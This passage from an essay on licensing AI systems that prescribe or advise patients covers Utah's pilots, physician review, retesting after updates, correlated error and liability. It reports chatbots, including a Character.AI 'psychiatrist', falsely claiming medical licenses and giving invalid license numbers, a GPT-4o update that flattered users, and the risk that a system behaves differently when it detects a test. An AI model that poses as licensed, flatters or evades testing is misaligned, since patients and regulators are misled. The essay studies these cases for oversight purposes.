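Doctronic gave the public a higher but less relevant figure. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. That result comes from the company's telehealth study, in which the system and the clinician agreed on the diagnosis much less often. Agreement on treatment is an easy test to pass, because two clinicians can recommend rest and fluids for different illnesses. The visits in the study also weren't prescription renewals.

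Even a high rate of agreement on renewals could be misleading. If 970 of 1,000 requests are routine and 30 need a physician's attention, a program that approved everything would agree with a careful physician 97 percent of the time but miss all 30 requests that needed attention. The useful figures are the share of those 30 that the system refers to a physician and the share of the 970 that it renews. These correspond to the sensitivity and specificity that the FDA required of IDx-DR. Physicians should also decide before they see the system's answer, because people tend to agree with a decision already in front of them.

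### The medical board's objection

The state did not consult its medical licensing board before the launch. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. Without that assessment, the board argued, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

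The state refused the next day. It replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal, medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, and the system had to check for side effects and interactions each time. The state could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety targets. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that the members had agreed on the letter outside a public meeting. But it invited them to review the data and help assess future proposals.

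The state had the better argument about Phase 1, since a physician was still doing what the board wanted a physician to do. Its reply is less convincing about Phase 3, which is the purpose of the program. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, raised that objection in May, warning that human review in programs like this one becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The board's comparison also omits that a busy physician may approve a refill request without looking closely at the record. The relevant question is how often the system would do worse than that.

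### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed a system from another company, Nolla Health, to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. A patient scans her face with an app and answers questions about her health. The system scores the acne and chooses from eight approved treatments, all applied to the skin. Nolla's chief executive said their side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness.

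Reports disagree about how much physicians will check. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, physicians review the first 100 prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy and the next 400 in weekly batches. After that, they review at least 10 percent each month. Both reports could be accurate about the first 500 prescriptions, because a physician would review every case, although for 400 of them the patient might already be using the cream. The reports conflict about later prescriptions. TechSpot's account is more likely to be right, since it is specific and follows the same pattern as the state's description of the Doctronic pilot.

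The acne system is high on one axis of the FDA's grid because it will eventually act alone, and low on the other because it can do little damage. That makes it a good place to try autonomous prescribing. Five hundred prescriptions without a serious error would put the upper bound on the rate of serious errors at 0.6 percent, and even that rate would probably mean a few people with sore skin or acne that needed stronger treatment. Because mistakes with acne do so little damage, success there would be poor evidence that a system could safely prescribe drugs that can kill.

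### Should a physician have to check every decision?

Utah treats physician review as a safeguard that it can reduce as evidence builds up. A 2026 article in *JAMA* went further and argued that requiring physicians to oversee AI systems may make the results worse. A physician who reviews a system's decisions will correct some mistakes but also change some correct decisions.

Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the physician corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the physician spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

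(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *f*.

Suppose a system is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. A physician who corrects half of the 300 mistakes and wrongly changes 3 percent of the correct decisions removes 150 errors and adds 21. If the system is right in 950 cases, the same physician removes 25 errors and adds about 28. The physician reviews equally well in both cases, but the review greatly improves the weaker system's results and makes the stronger system's results slightly worse.

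Several experiments suggest that physicians who use a good AI system lose some of its advantage. In the study by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers concluded that it was usually better to give a case to the radiologist or to the AI system than to both. In OpenAI's HealthBench study, physicians could improve on replies from the company's 2024 models, but not on those from its April 2025 models.

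The pattern also appears outside medicine. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined results from 106 experiments in many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The loss occurred mainly when the AI system on its own outperformed people, and adding AI tended to help when people were better.

Reviewers also miss mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. A regulator that relies on physicians to catch an AI system's errors should expect them to miss many.

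The main objection is that most of this evidence comes from simulations. The physicians in these studies read written cases or stored images, with no patient to examine and nothing at stake. Many had little practice with the tool. The researchers also gave the AI system a tidy summary of the facts, which removes one of the best reasons for having a physician involved. A physician may realize that a patient she knows is confused today, or has probably been sharing his oxycodone, when the system has no way to find out. Experiments that plant wrong suggestions may also exaggerate the problem, because the suggestions are wrong more often than a good system's would be.

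Trials in real clinics are more favorable to combining clinicians and AI. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to sort and mark mammograms found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44 percent less reading to do. At the Nairobi clinics, clinicians with an AI tool made fewer errors than those without one. Both studies show that AI can help clinicians, but they don't show whether clinicians improve on AI alone, because neither included a group of patients handled only by AI.

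The severity of errors also matters. In the example with 950 correct decisions, review would still be worthwhile if the 25 corrected mistakes included several overdoses and the 28 new ones were mostly short delays. A rule could require physicians to look only for dangerous orders and otherwise leave the system's decision alone. That would keep most of the benefit of review, and physicians would wrongly change fewer correct decisions.

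The *JAMA* argument is therefore a good reason for a license not to require review of every decision permanently. But it is a poor reason to skip that review at the start, because nobody knows whether a new system is right in 700 cases or 950 until someone has checked. Utah could help settle the dispute by randomly assigning low-risk renewals to review before or after the prescription goes out. Independent clinicians who don't know when each renewal was reviewed could then judge the decisions that patients actually received.

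## The license holder: model, product or company

A state can license a physician once and leave her alone for years, partly because she is one person whose skills change gradually. An AI system that renews prescriptions can change overnight, and its maker can run as many copies as there are patients. Before a state licenses such a system, it has to decide what the license attaches to. Existing proposals would attach it to the foundation model, the deployed system, one function of that system, or the company that runs it.

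### Four candidates

Bressman and colleagues would license the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which companies build their products. This avoids repeated testing, because if 200 companies build clinical products on one model, a single examination covers what those products have in common. The developer can also answer questions about the model that those companies can't.

A license for the model alone would miss whatever each company adds. Suppose two clinics use the same licensed model to answer patients who take oxycodone. One clinic instructs it to ask about drowsiness and alcohol before answering, while the other instructs it to keep replies short and avoid unnecessary referrals. The model has the same knowledge in both places, but the second clinic's patients are probably less safe, and examining the model alone would not reveal that. Bressman and colleagues leave this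 problem largely to the health system's AI committee, which would vet the model on site.

Results for a bare model can also understate what a product built on it can do. Hunt and colleagues tested general-purpose models on photographs of the retina without adapting them to the task, so a company that did adapt one might get much better results. The researchers also warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of images or areas of medicine.

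Patients encounter the deployed system, which consists of the model and its instructions, tools, data sources and safeguards. The FDA's discussion paper proposes testing this finished product. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a certificate for each deployment and defines a deployment by six features: the model, its training and operating data, the actions it can take, the role of humans, the means of shutting it down and the intended use. Under this definition, a renewal system that a nurse supervises by day and that runs alone at night counts as two deployments, because the human role differs. The certificate would expire on a set date, and the authority could revoke it after a serious incident. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends a similar conditional authorization for clinical AI, which would also specify the patient population and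 an accountable owner within the institution.

The main difficulty with licensing each deployment is the number of licenses. If 500 clinics connect one product to their own records and write their own instructions, the state would have to issue 500 licenses. It could instead license the product once, within stated limits, and leave each clinic to check its own installation, much as hospitals grant privileges to physicians who already have a license. Even then, a supplier could update the model without the product's maker noticing, and the license would no longer match the system in use.

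The AMA prefers to authorize a function and opposes licensing AI systems as physicians. Its framework for AI agents, published on October 13, 2026, uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines the term as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and distinguishes this from a license to practice medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic. The framework includes four questions about which tasks a tool may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions, as Vaidya reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026).

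The definition lets the AMA support permission for AI to perform a particular task without accepting AI as a new kind of provider. Some of its members worry about AI gaining that status. A 2026 resolution submitted to the AMA asked it to draft model legislation that would prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

A function is narrow enough to test thoroughly, but it is hard to ensure that a system stays within it. Bergman told Penn LDI that an autonomous system would hand over any case that was outside its scope or looked serious. Suppose a patient asks such a system to renew her blood pressure pills and mentions that she fainted last week. The system has to recognize that the request is no longer routine, and a test of only routine renewals would not show whether it can.

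A function such as "renewing blood pressure prescriptions" also stays the same when a company replaces the entire model. It can therefore define the scope of practice, but something else has to hold the license. The AMA's wording allows for this, since it refers to authorizing "an AI system" to work in a defined capacity.

The remaining candidate is the company. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would license "a corporate or legal entity" to operate clinical AI services. ALEC, which circulates model bills among state legislators, has yet to vote on its draft *Clinical AI Services Act*, which uses the same definition. A company has practical advantages as a license holder because it can sign an application, buy insurance and send someone to a hearing, and it continues to exist when the software changes.

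That continuity is also a weakness, because a company could earn its license with one system and treat patients with another. The Cicero Institute's bill partly addresses this by requiring companies to keep, for two years, an unalterable snapshot of every version they use, so that the state can rerun a particular decision. But the requirement excludes components that the company can't access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model, which writes the answer in many products. In those cases, an auditor could recover the instructions a system received about a patient's oxycodone but might be unable to reproduce its reply.

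A combination seems better than any of the four options alone. The company would hold the license and be responsible for it, and the license would cover a specific deployed system for named functions. The foundation model would not need its own license, but the company's license should name the exact model version, because changing the model changes the product.

### How a licensed system changes

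A new model version is the most obvious change. It usually performs better overall, but it can be worse at something the old version did well. Changing the instructions can matter as much. A company that adds "don't alarm the patient" to make its chatbot more pleasant might also make it slower to recommend emergency care.

Added tools create new ways to fail. A connection to a pharmacy database lets a system find the sleeping pills a patient forgot to mention. If the connection breaks and the system interprets an empty reply as "no other drugs", it may approve a dangerous combination that it would have asked about before the tool was added.

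The product's maker controls all of these changes unless it gets its model from a supplier. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA distinguishes in its paper between changes that the device company makes and updates by the developer of a third-party foundation model, and asks how companies should detect and evaluate those updates. Suppliers often let customers delay updates by staying on a fixed version, but they eventually retire old versions.

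An update can change a model's behavior while barely changing its exam score. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same name. The June version did only slightly worse on medical licensing questions, but its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because it had become less likely to follow a request to work step by step. Both versions are long obsolete, but a licensing body that reran only the medical questions would have concluded that little had changed.

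Software can also change very quickly now that AI writes so much of it. *Growing One's AI Tools* (Zhao, 2026) describes a conference interpreter with no programming training who used AI to build an interpreting tool. Over eight weeks in the fall of 2026, the interpreter saved 62 sets of changes and produced six numbered versions. One change cut the tool's median delay by more than a third the same afternoon the problem appeared. This is one person's account of a personal tool, and a company that sells medical software has good reasons to move more slowly. Still, a licensing system that assumes one new version a year would probably not suit this kind of development.

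### When to test again

Re-examining a system after every change is the strictest rule, but it would be very expensive. If each of those 62 changes had required reviewers to check 3,000 cases, at five minutes per case, the reviews would have taken 15,500 hours. Patients would also have to wait for urgent corrections while the licensing body finished its review. And the rule works only if someone knows that the system has changed, but a supplier's updates may go unnoticed.

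The FDA already allows a cheaper way to handle changes to medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The company describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to let its eye-screening software accept pictures from a second type of camera.

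Such a plan works well for changes that a company can foresee and describe. It is less suitable for a supplier's next model, whose behavior neither the company nor the FDA can describe beforehand. The company also runs the tests itself, so the regulator has to trust the results or audit them. To guard against biocreep, the plan should require the company to compare each update with the version that was originally licensed.

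Arnold & Porter describe a wider range of options in the FDA's paper. A company might only have to document some changes in its own quality records, but might need the agency's authorization before releasing others. The FDA also asks about a voluntary "master file", in which the developer of a foundation model would give the agency confidential information that companies building on the model could refer to in their applications. The developer would then not have to reveal its secrets to every customer. A master file would solve the problem of unannounced updates only if developers also had to report each change.

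Periodic retesting does not depend on anyone reporting a change. Bressman and colleagues propose yearly tests, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would require renewal every year or two. The cost is predictable, but a flaw introduced just after a test can remain until the next one. Suppose a system sees a million patients a year, an update introduces a flaw at a random time, and the next test is certain to find it. With yearly tests, the system would see about 500,000 patients, on average, before the flaw was found.

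| Time between tests | Average number of patients seen before the next test |
|---|---|
| One year | 500,000 |
| One month | about 42,000 |
| One day | about 1,400 |

Daily tests are feasible if a computer can grade them, and they could run on the version of the product that patients use, so they would also cover a supplier's updates. But automatic grading works best for questions with clear answers. Detecting a slight loss of judgment in complicated cases might take thousands of expert reviews, which would be too expensive to repeat every day.

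In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, although its usual pre-release tests had looked good. In a medical product, a model with that flaw might give in to a patient who insists on another oxycodone tablet. Retesting can catch the flaw only if the tests include such patients.

These methods work best together. A licensing body could require daily automatic tests, an approved plan for routine updates, and a new supervised period whenever the company replaces the model or asks for more autonomy. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends reassessment both at fixed intervals and after material changes, including a change of vendor or patient population. It also recommends letting at least one named party outside the team that deployed the system, such as a clinical safety office or a patient body,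 trigger a review. This is sensible because the people who notice a change may be nurses or patients who know nothing about the latest update.

### A thousand clinicians and a million patients

Retesting matters more for software than for people because every copy of a system can share the same flaw. Suppose each of 1,000 clinicians has a 1 percent chance of holding a dangerous misconception, such as believing that a certain sleeping pill is safe to take with oxycodone. Each sees 1,000 patients, and the clinicians' misconceptions are independent of each other. On average, ten clinicians hold it. The standard deviation is

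√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1 clinicians,

so about 10,000 patients are exposed to the misconception, give or take about 3,000. Now suppose that one AI system treats all one million patients and has the same 1 percent chance of the same flaw.

| | 1,000 clinicians | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients exposed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 3,100 | about 99,500 |
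| Chance that no patient is exposed | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that all one million are exposed | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

The averages are equal, but the system's flaw will never affect exactly 10,000 patients, because it affects either all patients or none. This is correlated error, the same mistake made in many cases at once because they share a cause.

Although the clinicians are no better on average, a licensing body has good reasons to care about the worst case too. Hospitals can cope with the patients of ten mistaken clinicians much more easily than with a million people who suddenly need a new prescription. The mistake may also be harder to recognize if one system treats everyone, because the overdose rate may look normal. When ten clinicians out of a thousand have unusually many overdoses among their patients, the other 990 provide a comparison.

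The example exaggerates the difference, because clinicians' mistakes are also correlated, as the mistaken teaching about opioids in the late 1990s showed. Copies of an AI system may also differ slightly between clinics that give them different instructions and records.

Using several systems reduces the risk only if their flaws are independent. If five independent systems each treat 200,000 patients and each has a 1 in 100 chance of having the flaw, the chance that all five have it is 1 in 10 billion. But if all five use the same foundation model and the flaw comes from that model, the chance is 1 in 100. A licensing body would therefore need to know which model each product uses, even if it licenses only the products.

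Shared software is also easier to correct, because one fix can reach every copy. If someone discovers the system's flaw after it has treated 100,000 patients and the company fixes it immediately, the average number exposed falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Correcting the clinicians means finding ten people among a thousand and persuading each to change a habit. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, whereas medicine usually takes much longer to correct a common misconception among physicians.

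But the correction is also an update, and it can introduce a new flaw everywhere at once. If a company makes ten updates a year and each has a 1 percent chance of introducing a dangerous flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw each year is nearly 10 percent. The company could reduce the harm by releasing each update to a few clinics first. Patients elsewhere would then be exposed to the old flaw a little longer, so a company correcting a deadly mistake might reasonably skip this step.

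### Certifying the aircraft and licensing the pilot

Aviation has long regulated identical copies of a complicated machine. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate, which states that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA licenses pilots separately, and the captain of a large aircraft or a jet also needs a rating for that type. The airline needs its own permission to operate.

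Much of this would suit clinical AI. A licensing body could evaluate one version of a system thoroughly and let the result cover every identical copy, as a type certificate does. Each clinic would still need a local check that its copy was connected to the right records and had the approved instructions. Major changes to an aircraft's design need new approval, while minor ones go through a simpler process, and a licensing body could treat software updates the same way. When the FAA finds a dangerous defect, it can order the owners of every affected aircraft to correct it. A licensing body would need similar power to order a correction to every copy of an AI system, or to shut them all down.

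Aviation's practice of licensing the pilot separately from the aircraft fits only some AI systems. If a clinician supervises the system, it makes sense to approve the product and also check that the clinician can use it well. Zhao similarly argues that examiners should assess interpreters together with their tools. But a system that prescribes on its own is both aircraft and pilot. No separately licensed person is there to notice when something looks wrong, so the product evaluation has to cover the judgment that aviation tests in pilots.

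Aircraft are also easier to keep unchanged than AI systems. An engine manufacturer can't replace the engines of a whole fleet overnight without telling the airline, but the supplier of a foundation model can do roughly that. Engineers protect an aircraft against part failures by adding a backup that is unlikely to fail at the same time. A second copy of the same AI model is a poor backup because it will often make the same mistake.

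Separate approvals can also leave gaps, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The FAA approved the MAX as a new version of an existing type. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not know this. Pilots of earlier 737s could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, and their manual did not describe the software. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

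After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded every MAX, and the FAA did not let the plane fly again until November 2020. Grounding the fleet stopped the shared flaw from causing a third crash, but telling the pilots about the software at the start would have been far better. Clinicians who supervise an AI system need the same kind of information. If an update makes the system less likely to ask for help with a patient who has kidney disease, they need to know before they next rely on it to ask.

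## Accountability and discipline without a human license holder

If a physician prescribes a fatal dose of oxycodone, the patient's family can report her to the state medical board and sue her for malpractice. If an AI system working alone prescribes the same dose, the state can order the company to shut the system down, but nobody necessarily loses a career. Some critics therefore think only people should be licensed.

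### What discipline achieves

The threat of losing a license gives physicians a reason to be careful, and revoking one keeps a dangerous physician away from future patients. Medical boards also publish many of their decisions, so patients and employers can look up a physician's record. The license also gives an injured patient an identifiable person to complain about. The board won't compensate her, but a court may.

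Removing an unfit practitioner is easier when it is software. A company that runs a system on its own servers can disable every copy within minutes, whereas a physician who loses a license in one state may try to work in another. If clinics run their own copies, the company has to rely on each clinic to stop using its copy.

A disciplinary record can be more useful for software than for a person, because a report about one copy applies to every identical copy. The public database that Bressman and colleagues propose could let a clinic in Ohio learn from an overdose in Utah. But a company could make a trivial change to a disciplined model and rename it, so the database would have to record each model's maker and the earlier version it came from.

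The threat of punishment won't make an AI system more careful, because it has no income, reputation or career to lose. A developer can train it to stop making a mistake, but only after the mistake is found. To deter mistakes beforehand, the threat has to be directed at the people who decide how much to test the system and when to release it.

An injured patient can't sue the software either, since it owns nothing. She has to find a company to sue, and several may have contributed to the decision that harmed her.

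### Character and fitness

A knowledge test can't show whether a candidate will act on what she knows, so licensing bodies also review applicants' past conduct. A comparable review of an AI system would have to cover the system's behavior and the record of the company behind it.

After Pennsylvania sued a company over a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist, a reporter for Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five sites gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. One of them, on the site Replika, at first declined to give advice and recommended a health care provider. It gave a false number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, so a test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed the behavior. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to have medical licenses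 under the same circumstances.

An examiner who asked the Replika chatbot only once would have passed it. A licensing body could instead test a system under thousands of different instructions and kinds of pressure, which no character committee can do with a human applicant. The results would still be less reliable if the system detected that it was being tested.

A company's record matters because its financial motives may influence how its software works. Practice Fusion, which made medical records software, took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer and built an on-screen alert meant to increase opioid prescribing. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the US Justice Department. Testing the software on opioid pharmacology would not have revealed the payment, but a review of who was paying the company might have.

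### Whether a license needs a holder who can be punished

The argument against giving an AI system a license of its own goes roughly like this:

1. A license protects the public only if its holder answers for the work.
2. Answering for the work means explaining decisions and facing a penalty for bad ones.
3. An AI system can do neither.
4. An AI system therefore should not hold a license.

A license can protect the public even when its holder cannot answer for the work. Testing an AI system before use and withdrawing it after a failure both protect patients, just as grounding the 737 MAX protected passengers even though an aircraft cannot be punished. But neither measure helps someone who has already been injured, or gives anyone a reason to prevent new mistakes.

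An AI system can give reasons for an oxycodone dose, but those reasons may not be what caused the decision. A physician's account may also be unreliable, especially if she gives it a year later while worried about a lawsuit. But investigators can test software in a way they can't test a person. If the company has kept the exact version, they can remove the patient's kidney disease from the record, rerun the decision and see whether the dose changes.

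The claim that an AI system can't face a meaningful penalty is much stronger. It shows that the system shouldn't be the only party answerable for its work. But it doesn't show that the license holder must be a person, because a company can also pay a fine, lose business and send someone to explain what happened.

### Hospitals, pharmacies and law firms

States already license hospitals and pharmacies as institutions. Regulators in England authorize law firms as well as individual solicitors, whereas American states generally license only individual lawyers. Regulators also discipline these institutions. In 2013 Walgreens agreed to pay $80 million over its handling of oxycodone and other controlled drugs, and six of its Florida pharmacies lost permission to dispense such drugs until 2014.

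The Walgreens case also shows a weakness of corporate discipline. The payment was about a tenth of a percent of the company's sales that year, and the company kept its thousands of other pharmacies open. A physician who lost her permission to prescribe for as long would probably have suffered far more. A fine can also be too large for a small company to pay.

Institutional licenses also work partly because licensed people work inside the institutions. A pharmacy normally has to name a pharmacist in charge, whom the state can discipline separately. In a hospital, physicians with their own licenses make the medical decisions. A company with an autonomous AI system might have no one comparable. Nonalgorithmic notes that, under the Cicero Institute's model bill, a company could lose its license, but the software would make the decisions and the bill would largely shield the one physician the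 company has to name.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked Pennsylvania's highest court to overturn a $207 million hospital malpractice verdict, according to Law360's *Pa. Justices Urged To Toss $207M UPenn Med Mal Verdict*. The Chamber argues that the verdict creates an unprecedented "team liability" because the jury did not find any individual employee negligent. If the court agrees, a patient might find it harder to win when software made the decision and no employee did anything wrong. The patient could still argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example in how it oversaw care, a claim Pennsylvania has recognized since 1991.

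A licensing body could deal with some of these problems in advance. It could require the company to name a person with the authority to shut the system down, and discipline that person for ignoring warnings. It could also keep records on owners and executives, so that they couldn't escape a revoked license by starting a new company.

### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose an AI system orders too much oxycodone for a patient with kidney disease, and the patient stops breathing and suffers brain damage. Existing proposals differ in how they would assign responsibility.

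| Approach | Who answers for the overdose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising clinician | The physician who approved the order or should have checked it | She may have had little chance of noticing the mistake |
| Bressman and colleagues | The clinician and institution for a restricted or high-risk function; the developer for a lower-risk function the system performs with some autonomy | Someone has to decide how autonomous the system really was |
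| AMA | Developer, health system and physician, each for what it could control | The patient has to find out who controlled what |
| Hospital and clinician groups | The developer | The clinic may have caused the mistake |

Holding the supervising clinician responsible is simple, because patients know who the clinician is and she usually has insurance. But if a physician reviews 200 orders a day from a system that makes one serious mistake in 1,000 orders, she will see one about every five days, and reviewers are bad at catching rare errors. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she could barely control.

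Bressman and colleagues would shift responsibility as the system gains autonomy. Dattani explains that developers would have to accept responsibility for lower-risk functions, including for malpractice. This gives developers a reason to limit autonomy until the system is ready. But a system may have more autonomy in practice than it does officially. If a physician has ten seconds to approve each order, the hospital can call the system supervised even though it is effectively working alone.

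According to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA's liability brief of October 29, 2026 divides responsibility by each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for design, health systems for where and how they use the product, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. This seems the fairest of the four divisions, but the AMA has an interest in it because it also wants to limit physicians' liability for AI errors.

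It could be hard on the patient, however. The overdose might result from a model update that made the system less careful about kidney disease, a clinic's instruction to avoid unnecessary referrals, and a physician's hasty approval. Each party could blame the other two, and the patient would need access to all their records to prove who was responsible.

Vaidya reported comments to the FDA from hospital and clinician groups that want developers to answer for safety and performance. That is not quite the same as making developers pay every injured patient. Holding the developer responsible works well for a flaw in the model, but badly if a clinic has connected the system to the wrong patient's records.

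A rule could combine the AMA's division with an easier claim for the patient. The company that holds the license would have to compensate her first, and could then recover part of the money from the clinic, the physician or the model's supplier. These parties know far more than she does about what went wrong, and they could agree on their shares by contract before anyone got hurt. The company would probably charge clinics more to cover the risk, and some companies might stay out of the market.

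### What insurers cover

A right to compensation helps a patient only to the extent that the patient can collect. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI liability, with total limits per organization in the eight figures. But it also reports that exclusions for generative AI began to appear in January 2026 in general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims such as injuries to the public.

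New AI insurance policies don't all cover the same thing. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by Armilla, that can pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Losses from a system that had always given dangerous doses to kidney patients might not qualify, because its performance would not have declined. Malpractice insurance usually covers a professional's own negligence. A clinic that lets an AI system prescribe would need to check that at least one of its policies covers the system's mistakes.

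Correlated error makes this harder to insure. Suppose a flawed update reaches a million patients and injures one in 10,000 of them, at a cost of $1 million per injury. The total is $100 million, which exceeds any eight-figure policy limit. If ten physicians with 1,000 patients each made the same mistake, the expected result would be a single $1 million claim, which one physician's ordinary policy could probably cover.

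Bauer also argues that having insurance is poor evidence of competence. The paper models a firm that uses AI and promises to pay clients if its staff fail to catch the AI's mistakes. A careful firm expects to pay less often than a careless one, so promising a larger payment costs it less. But if an insurer covers the promise without inspecting the firm, it charges careful and careless firms the same premium, so buying more insurance does not distinguish them.

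In the model, a promise can distinguish careful firms from careless ones only over a certain range of contract sizes. The width of that range is proportional to, at most,

*W* + (1 + *λ*) × *q* × *K*,

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's capacity, *λ* is the insurer's markup and *q* is the accuracy of its audit, from 0 to 1. For a firm with $1 million of its own and $10 million from an insurer that charges no markup, the result is $1 million without an audit, $6 million with *q* at 0.5 and $11 million with a perfect audit. This is theory, not evidence about how insurers behave, but it is a good reason for a licensing body not to accept proof of insurance as proof of safety. It could require a policy from an insurer that inspects the system.

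### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, accusing it of practicing medicine without a license. The company's platform, Character.AI, lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them. The suit appears to be the first by a state medical board under a medical practice act over an AI chatbot, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*.

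The case rests on a state investigator's conversation with a chatbot character called Emilie, which the platform described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and said that assessing whether medication could help was "within my remit as a Doctor". When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there and gave an invalid license number, according to the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

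Pennsylvania law lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof of an individual injury, so the board doesn't need to allege, and doesn't allege, that anyone suffered harm or that the chatbot's medical statements were wrong. That makes licensing law faster than a malpractice claim, which requires an injured patient. PPC Land reports that if the court finds unlawful practice, it must order the company to stop until the company obtains a license. Pennsylvania has no medical license that a chatbot or its maker could obtain, so the order would in effect be permanent.

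Character.AI argues in its defense that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* quotes a spokesperson as saying that users shouldn't rely on characters for "any type of professional advice". According to the law firm Dechert, the company also argues that someone who knows a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

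The reliance argument would work better against a user seeking damages than against the board, which doesn't have to show that anyone relied on Emilie. The fiction argument is more serious, because an actor who plays a psychiatrist on television isn't practicing medicine. But a television character doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms or give them a license number on request. A court could reasonably find the disclaimer insufficient when the chatbot directly contradicts it.

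No decision appears to have been published. The training company AI CERTs reported on its blog that a judge had scheduled a hearing for May 28 and had issued no temporary order before then. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12. It had more than $50 million in debt and planned to auction its assets, with a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

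Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits but generally not a state's enforcement of public safety law, so the board can probably continue. However, an order against the company might not bind whoever buys the platform. On October 14, a group of states that included Pennsylvania told the bankruptcy court they want any buyer to remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Disney's opening bid was well below the company's reported debt. If the final price were similar, a user who won damages would compete with other creditors and might collect only part of the award. The bankruptcy is therefore a good argument for requiring insurance before granting a license.

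### Laws on professional titles

Several states have passed laws aimed at chatbots that claim professional credentials. California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from using terms that falsely imply they have a health care license, and it lets the state's licensing boards act against the companies that develop or deploy them. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, narrower laws protect mental health titles in Tennessee and nursing titles in Oregon. A New York bill would go further and not let chatbot operators escape liability just by telling users they are talking to a machine. It passed the state Senate in May 2026, and Dechert reports that violations could cost up to $15,000 a day.

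These laws are easy to apply because a regulator can read the chatbot's words, and easy to comply with because a company only has to stop its chatbot from claiming a license. The chatbot could still tell someone in pain to take another oxycodone tablet. To stop that under existing licensing law, a court would have to decide when a conversation becomes medical practice. The Petrie-Flom Center's essay points out that this is especially hard in mental health, where the same conversation can be emotional support, diagnosis and treatment.

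Licensing AI systems would create a new problem for title laws. A system licensed to renew blood pressure prescriptions could truthfully advertise that it has a state license, and some patients would assume it had a physician's training. A licensing body could require the system to state exactly what it is licensed to do whenever it mentions the license.

### An AI law firm with solicitors who answer for it

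England has tried another arrangement, in which software does most of the work but people remain answerable. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized its first purely AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

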